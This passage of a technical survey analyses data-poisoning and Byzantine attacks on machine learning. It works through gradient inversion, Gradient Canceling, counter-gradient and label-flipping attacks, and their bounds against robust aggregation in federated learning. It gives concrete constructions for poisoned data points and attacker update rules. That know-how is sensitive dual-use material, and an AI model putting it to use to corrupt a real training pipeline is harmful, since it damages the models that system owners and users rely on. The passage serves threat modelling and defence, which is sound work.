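The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Hoang calls it the gradient inversion lemma. In linear regression, for any model α and any vector g, there is a data point whose gradient at α is g. The point x = g, y = αᵀg − 1 works because the prediction exceeds the label by 1, which makes the gradient equal to x. An attacker who knows the honest data can add up their gradients at the target model and construct a poisoned point whose gradient is the negative of that sum.

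A point at x = −300 would look odd next to a hundred points at x = 1, and many systems would reject it. Suppose a system accepts only x = 1 and values of y from 0 to 10. The attacker's best choice is y = 10, which has a gradient of 5 − 10 = −5, so the attacker needs 300/5 = 60 such points. The average label is then (100 · 2 + 60 · 10)/160 = 5, which confirms the count.

| What the system accepts | Poisoned points needed for slope 5 | Example |
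|---|---|---|
| Anything | 1 | x = −300, y = −1501 |
| x = 1, any y | 1 | x = 1, y = 305 |
| Any x, y from −10 to 10 | 60 | x = 1, y = 10 |
| x = 1, y from 0 to 10 | 60 | x = 1, y = 10 |
| x = 1, y from 0 to 6 | 300 | x = 1, y = 6 |
| x = 1, y from 0 to 5 | Impossible | |

Hoang notes that limits on the features x prevent gradient inversion. The second row shows that these limits are not enough in least-squares regression, because an extreme label y can make up for a modest x, so the limit on y is the one that matters in this example.

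One outlier is enough to reach the target when inputs are unlimited, however much honest data there is, but limits on each input mean the attacker needs a fixed share of the data for a given target. With 200 honest points, the attacker would therefore need 120 poisoned ones. The share grows as the target gets farther away. With y at most 10 and 100 honest points, reaching slope 3 takes 15 poisoned points and slope 8 takes 300, while no number of points is enough for slope 10.

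### Adding one point at a time

In a model with many parameters, the best poisoned points are less obvious. Suya and colleagues find them with a loop:

1. Train a model on the honest data and the poisoned points chosen so far.
2. Among all the data points that the system would accept, find the one with the largest loss gap, which is its loss under the current model minus its loss under the target model.
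3. Add this point to the poisoned data and start again. Stop when the largest gap falls below a chosen threshold.

In the example with x = 1 and y from 0 to 10, the first model has slope 2. The point y = 10 has a loss of 32 under this model and 12.5 under the target. This gap of 19.5 is the largest for any acceptable point, and the same point has the largest gap in every later step. The slope is 2.73 after 10 steps, 3.85 after 30, and exactly 5 after 60.

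The largest loss gap also measures how far the trained model still is from the target. Suya and colleagues prove that among the models of the first T steps there is one whose largest gap is at most

(R(T) + L(target) − L(clean)) / (γT)

Here L(target) and L(clean) are the total losses of the target model and the honestly trained model on the honest data, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. R(T) is a bound on the regret, which is the amount by which the successive models do worse than the best single model in hindsight. The proof treats each training run as a move in a game: the trainer picks the model that fits all the data so far, and the attacker answers with the point that this model handles worst compared with the target. A known result says that the trainer's regret grows only like log T. The sum of all the gaps is bounded by this regret plus the target's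 disadvantage on the honest data, so the smallest gap has to shrink roughly like (log T)/T. (The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, one over the square root of the number of points.)

The theorem requires a convex loss and suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). The target must also be attainable, meaning that some set of acceptable data would produce it. For example, a slope of 12 is not attainable if y cannot exceed 10.

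A second theorem gives a minimum. Leaving out the terms for regularisation, it states that for every rival model θ

number of poisoned points ≥ (L(target) − L(θ)) / (largest loss gap between θ and the target)

The numerator is the rival's lead on the honest data, and the denominator is the most that a single poisoned point can reduce this lead. With too few points, the rival still has the lower loss and training will not end at the target. In the example, the target has a total loss of 450 on the honest data. A rival with slope 2 has a loss of 0, and each poisoned point reduces its lead by at most 19.5, so the attacker needs at least 24 points. A rival with slope 4 raises the minimum to 46, and rivals with slopes closer to 5 raise it to 60. The loop used 60 points, which is the fewest that could work in this example.

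### Results on real data

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets. Adult contains census records of 15,682 people, each labeled as having a high or low income. The attacker wanted the model to classify everyone in one low-income cluster as having a high income. MNIST 1–7 has 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish has 1,800 images of dogs and fish. On these two image sets, the attacker wanted to raise the overall error.

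For comparison, they ran the KKT attack, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had developed in work on poisoned data that gets past filters. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of optimisation theory. It tries to produce the target model exactly, using copies of just two distinct points, and needs the number of copies in advance.

The table gives accuracy after poisoning, measured on the targeted cluster for Adult and on all test data for the other two data sets. Before poisoning, accuracy was 100% on the Adult clusters and between 98.5% and 99.1% on the other two data sets.

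| Data and model | Target | Poisoned points (share) | Proven minimum | Accuracy, one-at-a-time attack | Accuracy, KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, SVM | All wrong in one cluster | 1,866 (12%) | 1,667 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Adult, logistic regression | All wrong in one cluster | 1,630 (10%) | – | 0.5% | 95.8% |
| MNIST 1–7, SVM | 10% error | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1–7, SVM | 15% error | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
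| MNIST 1–7, logistic regression | 10% error | 2,113 (16%) | – | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Dogfish, SVM | 20% error | 89 (5%) | 45 | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Dogfish, logistic regression | 20% error | 120 (7%) | – | 80.7% | 99.5% |

With SVMs, the two attacks did about equally well on overall error, though KKT was better in one case. With logistic regression, KKT mostly failed because its search problem is no longer convex. The minimum is missing for logistic regression because nobody can compute its largest loss gap with certainty.

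The proven minimum applies only to one particular target model, and an attacker may need fewer poisoning points to reach another model with the same error. Suya and colleagues showed this by searching for targets that fit the honest data better. With the original target for 10% error on MNIST 1–7, the SVM attack has a proven minimum of 3,850 points. With a new target of almost the same accuracy, the attack needed only 2,432.

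### A threshold for logistic regression

Lu and colleagues ask which models data poisoning can reach at all. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the honest data at the target model w, g(ν) the average gradient of the poisoned data there, and ε the poisoning share. They call w reachable if some poisoned data satisfy

g(μ) + ε · g(ν) = 0

The gradient of the loss on the mixed data is zero at w. If the loss is convex, w minimises it. Otherwise, w is only guaranteed to be a stationary point.

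For logistic regression, this leads to a simple formula. Write the two labels as +1 and −1 and let t = y · wᵀx. The target model classifies a point correctly if t is positive, and a larger t means more confidence. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the inner product of a point's gradient with w is

−t / (1 + eᵗ)

This expression is never lower than about −0.278, a value it takes at t ≈ 1.278. To cancel the honest gradients, the attacker has to offset their inner product with w, which is ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ per honest point, and each poisoned point can contribute at most 0.278. The poisoning share must therefore be at least

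τ = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.278

For example, if ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is 0.05, τ is about 0.18, so the attacker needs a poisoning share of about 18%, or 1,800 poisoned points for every 10,000 honest ones. If the inner product is negative, any positive share is enough. If the attacker can choose any feature vector, reaching the threshold is also sufficient, as long as the inner product is not zero. Calculating τ requires the honest data and the target, but no training.

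The quantity ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is the rate at which the honest loss would fall if all the target's parameters shrank by the same small percentage. When it is large, a less confident version of the target fits the honest data better, and the poisoned data have to offset that. Outliers are of little use for this, because a point that the target gets badly wrong has a large gradient that also pushes towards less confidence. Points that the target classifies correctly with near certainty have almost no gradient. The most effective poisoned point is one that the target classifies correctly with a probability of about 78%.

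Least-squares regression has no such threshold. With t = wᵀx, the inner product is t(t − y), and the attacker can make it as negative as they like, for instance with y = 2t and a large t. If y has to lie between −10 and 10, however, the inner product cannot fall below −25. In the example with slope 5, ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is 5 · 3 = 15, so the share is 15/25 = 60%, the same sixty points per hundred as before.

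The 0.278 limit also conflicts with Hoang's claim that a single poisoned point can produce any logistic model. With 10,000 honest points and an average inner product of 0.05, the attacker has to offset a total of 500, and one point offsets at most 0.278. The error is in the data point that Hoang constructs to extend the gradient inversion lemma to logistic regression. For a model whose only parameter is 1, the constructed point has a gradient of about −0.09 instead of the desired −1. The single-point result therefore holds for linear regression but not for logistic regression in general.

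The threshold applies to exact parameters, which an attacker may not care about. Halving all the parameters of a logistic model lowers its confidence but leaves every predicted class the same. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three honest points: x = 1 and x = −1 with a positive label, and x = 0 with a negative one. Honest training gives a model that predicts "positive" everywhere with a probability of 2/3. Doubling its parameters raises the probability to 4/5 without changing any predicted class. An attacker needs to add two poisoned points to the three honest ones to reach this second model.

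### Neural networks

For neural networks, Lu and colleagues derive the threshold from the last layer alone. The attacker must also cancel the gradients in all the other layers, so an attacker with a share below τ cannot reach the target, but a share above τ does not guarantee success. With more than two classes, a larger constant replaces 0.278, about 1.1 for ten classes.

Their attack, Gradient Canceling, needs a target model. They produce one by overwriting the parameters of an honestly trained network with small changes that do a lot of damage. This requires access to the model, but it shows which small changes are harmful. On MNIST, such a change lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier) by 24.8 percentage points. An earlier data poisoning attack, TGDA, had changed the parameters more but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

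Gradient Canceling then starts from a random sample of clean images, keeps their labels, and adjusts the pixels until the gradients at the target nearly cancel. Lu and colleagues then train a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls at various poisoning shares. A share of 100% means as many poisoned images as clean ones. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are widely used image networks, and TinyImageNet is a collection of images in 200 classes.

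| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Drop at the target itself | τ | Drop at 3% | Drop at 10% | Drop at 100% | TGDA at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0% | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
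| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

A defender should not treat τ as a safe level. In the first row, the attacker would need more poisoned than clean images to reach the target, but a share of 10% already does nine-tenths of the damage. The retrained model differs from the target but is almost as bad. The table's τ values also come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more indicative in practice. The proven thresholds are about four times lower for ten classes and eleven times lower for 200. For the first row, the proven threshold is about 0.29, still well above 10%.

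A simple limit on inputs makes the attack a good deal weaker, as in the regression with one slope. When Lu and colleagues forced the pixels of the poisoned images back into the range of the clean ones, the drop for logistic regression at a share of 10% shrank from 63.8 to 26.8 points, and the drop for the convolutional network shrank from 20.1 to 12.5.

The attacker can gain as much by choosing a better target. Halving every parameter of the logistic regression target lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 without changing the target's predicted labels. At a share of 3%, this increased the drop in accuracy from 23 to 44 points.

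Suya and colleagues had less success with neural networks, for which their theorems do not hold. They tried to make a small network misread ones as sevens. The loss gap shrank as intended, but accuracy on the ones fell by less than 2%, even with a poisoning share of 55%. The attack began to work when they restricted the poisoned points to real images with a wrong label and gave the attacker the network's random starting parameters. When the attacker did not know the starting parameters, the results varied widely, but the attack still did better on average than simply adding mislabelled images. It remained unstable on convolutional networks.

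### What the attacker has to know and find

Both papers assume an attacker who knows the honest training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Suya and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic in many settings. A real attacker who knows less may achieve less than the measured attacks did. The lower bounds on the number of poisoned points still hold, because an attacker who knows less needs at least as many.

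An attacker with little knowledge may have to aim for a harmful outcome rather than a chosen model. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who can only flip training labels and wants a particular test point to receive a chosen label. This attacker knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but doesn't know the loss function, the training procedure or the resulting parameters. Aiming at exact parameters would make little sense, because the same poisoned data lead to different parameters under different loss functions.

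Even a fully informed attacker has to find a good target, and there is no systematic method for this. Suya and colleagues report that the best targets have a low loss on the honest data and a higher error than the attacker wants. Lu and colleagues generate increasingly damaged models and discard those whose τ exceeds the available share. They run Gradient Canceling on the rest, keep those whose gradients nearly cancel, and choose the one with the largest drop in accuracy on validation data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the same two phases, finding first the target and then the data, and uses Gradient Canceling as the baseline for a newer attack on accuracy.

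A target model is easier to find if the attacker wants only one wrong answer, because a model close to the honest one is usually enough. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the honestly trained model and take one gradient step towards the wrong answer for a chosen image. The smallest step that changes the answer gives a target model, and the formula of Lu and colleagues gives a lower bound on the poisoned data needed to reach it. Xu and colleagues use the step size and the bound to predict which images are easiest to attack, without carrying out an attack.

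Some images are much easier to attack than others. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. They repeated every attack eight times, and poisoned images made up 1% of the training set. On average, 79% of the attempts succeeded. But 59% of the 900 combinations of image and class succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the trials. Images that the honest model classified inconsistently during training were the easiest targets, with an average success rate of 94%. For images that it classified consistently, the rate was as low as 47% for some of the wrong classes.

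## State the attacker's means: false gradients or false data

Many systems never accept gradients from participants. A video platform, for example, records what its users watch and like, and trains the model on its own machines. Users can give it false data but not false gradients, so a threat model for the platform could leave gradient attacks out. Shejwalkar and co-authors argued in 2022 that gradient attacks are unrealistic even in practical federated learning, where participants compute the updates themselves.

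Limiting the attacker to false data does not always make a system easier to protect. If the loss is convex, such an attacker can often drive the model to the same parameters as one who sends false gradients. The restriction matters more for neural networks and for performance on new data.

### A shared model and personal models

In their 2022 paper on the equivalence of the two kinds of attack, Farhadkhani and colleagues study personalised federated learning. Each of N participants trains a local model θₙ on their own data Dₙ, and a shared model ρ connects the local ones. The system looks for the models that minimise

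Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σₙ R(ρ, θₙ)

Lₙ is the loss of participant n's local model on their own data. R penalizes the local model's distance from the shared model, using either the squared distance, λ‖ρ − θₙ‖², or the plain distance, λ‖ρ − θₙ‖, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A smoothed version of the plain distance behaves similarly. As λ grows without limit, the local models merge with the shared one, which gives ordinary federated learning.

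In each round, the server sends out ρ. The participants update their local models and report the gradient of the penalty with respect to ρ, and the server sums these gradients and takes a step. With the squared penalty, the correct gradient is 2λ(ρ − θₙ), which can be any vector. With the plain distance, the correct gradient is never longer than λ, so the server can ignore any longer vector as false.

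Suppose λ = 1 and ten honest participants have so much data that their local models stay at 2. An eleventh participant wants the shared model to be 5. At ρ = 5, each honest participant reports 2 · (5 − 2) = 6, and the ten reports add up to 60. With the squared penalty, the attacker can cancel them in three ways:

- In a gradient attack, the attacker simply reports −60.
- In a model attack, the attacker fixes their local model at 35 and computes the gradient correctly, which gives 2 · (5 − 35) = −60.
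- In a data poisoning attack, the attacker supplies many data points on the line y = 35x, trains on them as the protocol requires, and ends up with a local model close to 35.

The shared model is then the average of ten 2s and one 35, which is 5.

### The equivalence theorem

Data poisoning works in this example only if the system learns 35 from data that fit 35. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this condition local PAC* learning, after "probably approximately correct", a standard notion in learning theory. (The asterisk indicates that they ignore how much computation learning takes.) It requires that for any group of participants, any preferred models, any data from everybody else, and any ε and δ above zero, some number of honest data points per group member is enough. Enough means that if everyone in the group supplies at least that many, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ each of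 them gets a local model within ε of the one they prefer.

The condition is attractive for honest participants because it guarantees that contributing more data eventually gets them the model they want. The paper proves that the condition holds for linear and logistic regression if the inputs are bounded and varied enough. Each local loss is a sum over data points rather than an average, so the data outweigh the penalty once there are enough of them.

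The theorem assumes local PAC* learning, convex local losses, a constant learning rate and one of the penalties above. Then, for any target model and any data from the other participants, these two statements are equivalent:

- An attacker can send a converging sequence of gradients that brings the shared model to the target.
- For every ε > 0, the attacker can supply a data set that brings the shared model to within ε of the target.

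The proof uses the model attack as an intermediate step. If the attacker's gradients settle at a vector g, training behaves as if it were minimising the honest participants' loss plus gᵀρ. The attacker looks for a local model whose correct gradient at the target is g. With the squared penalty, this model is the target minus g/(2λ), which in the example is 5 + 60/2 = 35.

Next, the attacker labels a large data set with this local model. Local PAC* learning ensures that training on this data recovers the model almost exactly, so by continuity the shared model ends close to the target. Conversely, training on any false data set gives the attacker some final local model, and an attacker who fixes that model from the start and reports its correct gradients gets the same shared model.

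In linear regression, the gradient inversion trick from the previous section lets the attacker replace the whole false data set with a single data point. In the example, the point x = −60, y = −2101 is enough. With twenty honest participants, it would have to be x = −120, y = −7801. The feature grows in proportion to the number of participants and the label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch the point in a large system. According to the paper, the attacker can instead spread the attack over many points with features of ordinary size, but this requires on the order of N² points.

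The theorem assumes convexity and convergence, which excludes some important attacks. It does not cover a gradient attacker who keeps the server from ever converging, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues. It also does not cover an attacker who pushes the model towards the wrong minimum in one early round and then behaves honestly, because that works only when the loss is not convex. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the false data set, so if the server caps the number of data points per participant, a gradient attacker may be able to reach models that a data poisoner cannot.

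### The counter-gradient attack

To send −60 in the example, the attacker has to know what the others will report. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that the attacker can work this out from the shared model itself. The server publishes the model in every round, and the change from one round to the next reveals the sum of all the reported gradients. The attacker subtracts their own report and assumes that the others will send roughly the same again:

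estimate = (ρₜ₋₁ − ρₜ)/γ − (attacker's last gradient)

next gradient = (ρₜ − target)/γ − estimate

Here γ is the learning rate. If the estimate is right, the shared model equals the target in the next round. The paper calls this the counter-gradient attack. The attacker needs to know only the learning rate, the last two shared models and a target, which is far less than the omniscient attacker of the Byzantine model knows.

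The table continues the example with γ = 0.01. The shared model has already reached 2 when the attacker joins.

| Round | Shared model | Others' true sum | Attacker's estimate | Attacker sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −300 |
| 2 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 48 | 60 | −120 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 62.4 | 48 | −36 |
| 5 | 4.86 | 57.1 | 62.4 | −76.8 |
| Limit | 5 | 60 | 60 | −60 |

The estimate is always one round out of date, so the model overshoots at first. The errors shrink because the honest gradients change less and less between rounds. For the squared penalty, the paper proves that the attack reaches its target if the loss is convex and smooth, the learning rate is small enough, and the honest participants fully re-optimise their local models in every round.

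Using the plain distance stops the attack in this example. Each honest participant now reports 1 whenever the shared model is above 2, and the attacker cannot report anything below −1. The ten honest reports outweigh the attacker's, so the shared model returns to 2. With the local models fixed, minimising the sum of plain distances gives their geometric median, the robust rule from the first section.

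An attacker can still change the shared model when honest participants disagree. If five of them hold 1 and five hold 3, an attacker with a local model of 35 moves the shared model to 3 but no further. For the smoothed distance, the paper shows that a counter-gradient attack that converges either reaches its target or ends with the attacker sending a gradient that points honestly towards that target. This does not make honesty the best strategy, because earlier work had shown that participants can gain slightly by misreporting under the geometric median.

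### Ten honest users and one attacker

Farhadkhani and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST with ten honest users, who each had 6,000 images. The attacker's target was a model that labels every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, so its accuracy is zero. The single attacker brought the shared model to this target with the squared penalty but failed with the plain distance. A similar attack succeeded on the last layer of a neural network trained on CIFAR-10.

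They then turned the gradient attack into a data poisoning attack against the squared penalty. In principle, the attacker could label random images with the local model from the model attack, but this might require a huge number of images. It is more efficient to use images that this local model considers about equally likely to be any of the ten digits, because their labels reveal the most about where the boundaries between the digits lie. The attacker achieved the complete relabelling with 2,000 such images, or 3.3% of the honest users' 60,000. This was a third as many images as each honest user supplied.

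These images contain pixel values outside the normal range, so a server that checks its inputs would reject them. The paper also reports an equally effective version with valid pixel values, which would pass such a check but needs considerably more images.

The equivalence means that the earlier error floor, f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between honest participants, also applies to data poisoning. More honest data doesn't lower this floor, since the result holds even if every honest participant answers unlimited queries from the server.

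A data poisoner is also harder to expose than a gradient attacker, whose reports may change suspiciously from round to round. The poisoner can hand over its entire data set and show that it computed every gradient correctly from that data.

### Neural networks and fresh poison at every step

The theorem does not extend to whole neural networks. Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters, for example when two neurons are swapped, so the data cannot determine a unique parameter vector. At most, the theorem applies to the last layer when the earlier layers are fixed, and only if the attacker can produce an input that those layers map to a chosen vector.

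In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested experimentally how much harm false data can do to a whole network. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair, because gradient attackers could react to the model at every step while data poisoners had to choose all their data in advance. So they let both attackers choose a new attack at every step. The attacker sees the current parameters and knows the training procedure, but cannot see the current batch of honest examples and has only other data from the same distribution.

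At each step, the attacker computes a false gradient and searches for images that produce a similar one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the network has parameters, so an exact match may not exist. In the main experiments, the attacker used only valid pixel values.

The most successful version imitated the gradients of *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that slightly falsifies every coordinate. With plain gradient steps and averaging, poisoned images that made up 1% of each batch (counting the poison itself) caused training to diverge in three of four runs, and accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. When the server used MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% bad inputs, 5% poison still did severe damage.

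The same attack largely failed when the server trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the steps. But false gradients succeeded as easily against Adam as against plain gradient descent. The table shows the best validation accuracy with Adam and averaging, and how many passes through the training data the poisoned model took to reach it.

| Share of each batch | Accuracy, false gradients | Accuracy, false images | Passes, false images |
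|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

In this setting, an attacker who has only data can make training slower and more expensive but cannot ruin the model. The attack did most harm when pixel values were unlimited, less when images had to be valid, and least when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. A small vision transformer was also vulnerable, but much less so and only at higher shares of poisoned data.

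The 1% figure means 1% of every batch, and the attacker makes new images for each batch after seeing the latest parameters. A participant who uploads data throughout training may be able to do this. Someone who puts false pages on the web and waits for a crawler has to decide everything in advance. The attacker in Lu and colleagues' experiments also had to do so, and a poisoning share of 3% seriously damaged a CIFAR-10 network but left it usable. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case and suggest that future work should limit how often the attacker can recompute the poison.

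### Loss on the training data

Two further results seem to disagree about whether false gradients are worse than false data because they measure different quantities. One measures loss on the honest participants' own distributions when every step uses fresh data, and the other measures the difference in loss between old and new data.

In their 2024 work on Byzantine robust optimisation, Farhadkhani and colleagues measure harm by the excess loss, which is the honest participants' average loss under the final model minus the lowest average loss that any model could achieve. They assume that the loss is smooth and that the squared length of its gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss, for some μ > 0. The second condition allows some non-convex losses but rules out stationary points that are not minima. As before, G² bounds the spread of the honest participants' gradients.

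Under these assumptions, f data poisoners among n participants can force an excess loss of order

(f/n) · G²/μ

on any method that learns from gradients. Against fully Byzantine participants, a combination of momentum (each participant averages its own gradients over time) and the trimmed mean achieves an excess loss of the same order, as long as f stays clearly below n/2. Assuming that attackers can only supply data would therefore not lead to a better guarantee, except perhaps by a constant factor.

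The constant factor may be large, however. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − x)², G² and μ are both 1, and 20 of 100 participants are dishonest. If 80 participants hold the value 0 and 20 hold 2.31, the dishonest ones could be the 20, or they could be among the 80. The honest mean is 0 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. The midpoint gives an excess loss of 0.04 in both cases, and any other output does worse in one of them. With the same numbers, the paper's upper bound for the trimmed mean against Byzantine participants is 12, almost 300 times as much. The true worst case for data poisoning lies between the two, and a defence designed only against false data might do noticeably better than the Byzantine guarantee.

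The 2024 paper also compares two ways of spreading the poison. If an attacker can corrupt b of the m data points of every participant, as well as all the data of f participants, the unavoidable excess loss is of order

(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

where σ² measures how much gradients vary within one participant's data. Corrupting a tenth of the participants completely is therefore worse than corrupting a tenth of everyone's data if participants differ from one another more than each one's data points do. A threat model for hospitals would have to distinguish between an attacker who takes over one hospital's database and one who can tamper with a few records in every hospital.

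### Loss on new data

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026, retitled from their 2025 paper) studies the gap between training and test performance, called the generalisation error. It bounds this gap through stability, the largest change in the loss on any test example that replacing one honest training example can cause. If one replacement can change the model a lot, the model depends too heavily on individual training examples.

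The analysis covers SMEA, a robust rule that averages the group of n − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. For convex losses with bounded gradients, data poisoning worsens stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). For Byzantine participants, the amount is at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)), but the proof of this lower bound requires at least a third of the participants to be dishonest.

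| Dishonest among 100 | Data poisoning | Byzantine participants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | at most 0.50 |
| 34 | 0.52 | at least 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | at least 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | at least 4.95 |

All figures leave out constant factors. For 20 dishonest participants, the formula √(f/(n − 2f)) would give 0.58, but the lower bound does not apply in that case. The paper proves only an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)), or 0.50, so it is unknown whether the two kinds of attack differ there by more than a constant factor. In a small simulation with 15 participants, the Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error for every number of attackers from one to seven.

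Byzantine participants do more harm than data poisoners because they can react to honest participants' messages during training. In the proof, they watch those messages and send one vector if a certain training example is present and a very different one if it is not, so that single example determines the final model. Data poisoners have to choose their data before training starts, so they cannot react to whether that example is present.

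Attackers can still exploit the aggregation rule. Suppose three participants report the gradients 0, −1 and 0.99, and one of them may be dishonest. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns about 0.5. If changing one example moves the first gradient from 0 to −0.02, the closest pair becomes −0.02 and −1, and the rule returns −0.51, which moves the model in the opposite direction. This kind of instability accounts for the term f/(n − f), which plain averaging of honest gradients would not have.

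None of this contradicts the 2024 result. An analysis of training loss depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction at each step, and in the worst case false data make that estimate as inaccurate as false gradients do. In the 2024 analysis of training with random samples, honest participants also draw fresh data at every step, so the model cannot depend too heavily on a fixed training set. Boudou and colleagues consider the more common case where each participant has a fixed data set. They add that the 2022 equivalence concerns the classic method without robust aggregation.

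In the constructed example that the paper uses to prove the gap in generalisation error, Byzantine attackers cause at least about twice as much error as poisoners, up to constants, but both errors may be small unless training runs for a long time. The generalisation error there equals the stability figure divided by 4(n − f), or by 240 when 40 of 100 participants are dishonest.

### When to leave gradient attacks out

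A threat model can exclude gradient attacks if the server receives the raw data and computes every gradient itself. If participants compute the gradients, it can exclude these attacks only if participants must prove that they computed the gradients correctly from data fixed beforehand. Without that proof, excluding them assumes that attackers won't bother to send false gradients, which anyone who can modify the software on their own phone can do.

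It then has to say what "only data" means, because the results above depend on it:

- Does each participant commit to a data set before training, or can they add data while watching the model? The 1% result for neural networks relies on constant access.
- Which inputs does the server accept, and how many from each participant? The equivalence theorem assumes as many as the attacker needs.
- Does the defender promise a low loss on honest training data or good performance on new data? Only for new data, and only with at least a third of the participants dishonest, is there a proof that false gradients are worse by more than a constant factor.

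Excluding gradient attacks hardly improves the worst case for a linear or logistic model on a platform with open uploads. It helps much more for a neural network trained with Adam on data that participants submit once, though the evidence for this comes from experiments with particular attacks, not a proof.

### Attackers who can only change labels

Some participants cannot choose their own inputs. When a company has workers label images, for example, it supplies both the images and a fixed list of labels. A dishonest worker can give wrong labels but cannot add or alter images.

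El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, assume that this attacker has full knowledge of the model and the gradients and can choose new label changes in every round. The attacker has access to a fraction k of the examples in each batch and may change the labels of a fraction b of those, so a fraction k · b of all labels end up wrong. The attacker chooses the changes that turn the average gradient as far as possible away from the honest one. For logistic regression with averaging, this is easy to do by calculating how much each possible change would help and making the most helpful ones until the limit is reached. This method is optimal for a single round, but not necessarily for training as a whole.

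A wrong label does limited damage. In logistic regression with several classes, changing one label changes that example's gradient by √2 times the length of its feature vector. If all feature vectors have length 1, as in the experiments, flipping 5% of the labels moves the average gradient by at most 0.07. Like the attack that slightly falsifies every coordinate, this shift matters mainly near the end of training.

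On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and they did measurable damage when only 5% of the labels were wrong. For the same number of flips, an attacker with access to more of the data often did more harm than one who could flip a larger share of the labels in a small part of it. An attacker who can flip 5% of a batch's labels can choose the most harmful ones if the whole batch is accessible, but has no such choice if only 5% of it is.

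Label flips also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and did almost as much damage as the gradient attack from *A Little Is Enough*. This comparison somewhat overstates the strength of the label attack. The trimmed mean removed only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the attacks affected between 5% and 45%, so its guarantee did not apply for most of that range. An attacker who flips 10% of all labels may also have access to far more than 10% of the data, whereas the gradient attacker controlled exactly 10% of the participants.

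Robust aggregation can be the wrong choice against label flipping when participants' data differ. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) reach this conclusion in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Their experiments include small networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

Suppose 50 honest participants report 0 and 30 report 1, so the honest mean is 0.375. Another 20 are dishonest, but the system accepts only values from 0 to 1.

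| Rule | All attackers report 0 | All attackers report 1 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Median | 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The average does best because the limit on reports restrains the attackers, while the robust rules discard honest participants who disagree with the majority. If the attackers could report any number, the ranking would reverse. Twenty reports of −1000 would move the average to about −200 but leave the trimmed mean at 0.17.

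## Count the attackers: fake accounts, hijacked accounts and real users with a stake

The guarantees and experiments so far take the number of dishonest participants, f, as given. The last example's choice of 20 dishonest participants out of 100 was arbitrary. A threat model for a real system needs a justified estimate of f, which depends on how an attacker obtains participants, what each one costs, and how many genuine users have reasons to misreport.

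### One party, many identities

In a peer-to-peer network, computers store files and do calculations for one another without a central operator. Such networks use redundancy to guard against hostile members, for example by storing each file with several members in case one destroys it. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur pointed out that redundancy doesn't help if those members are really one party using different names. He called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

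Without an authority that vouches for identities, a system can only ask each identity to prove that it has resources of its own, for instance by solving a computational puzzle or storing a large block of data. Douceur proved that such tests have four weaknesses:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can pass as ρ members. If the system has to admit old phones, a room full of servers can pass as a crowd.
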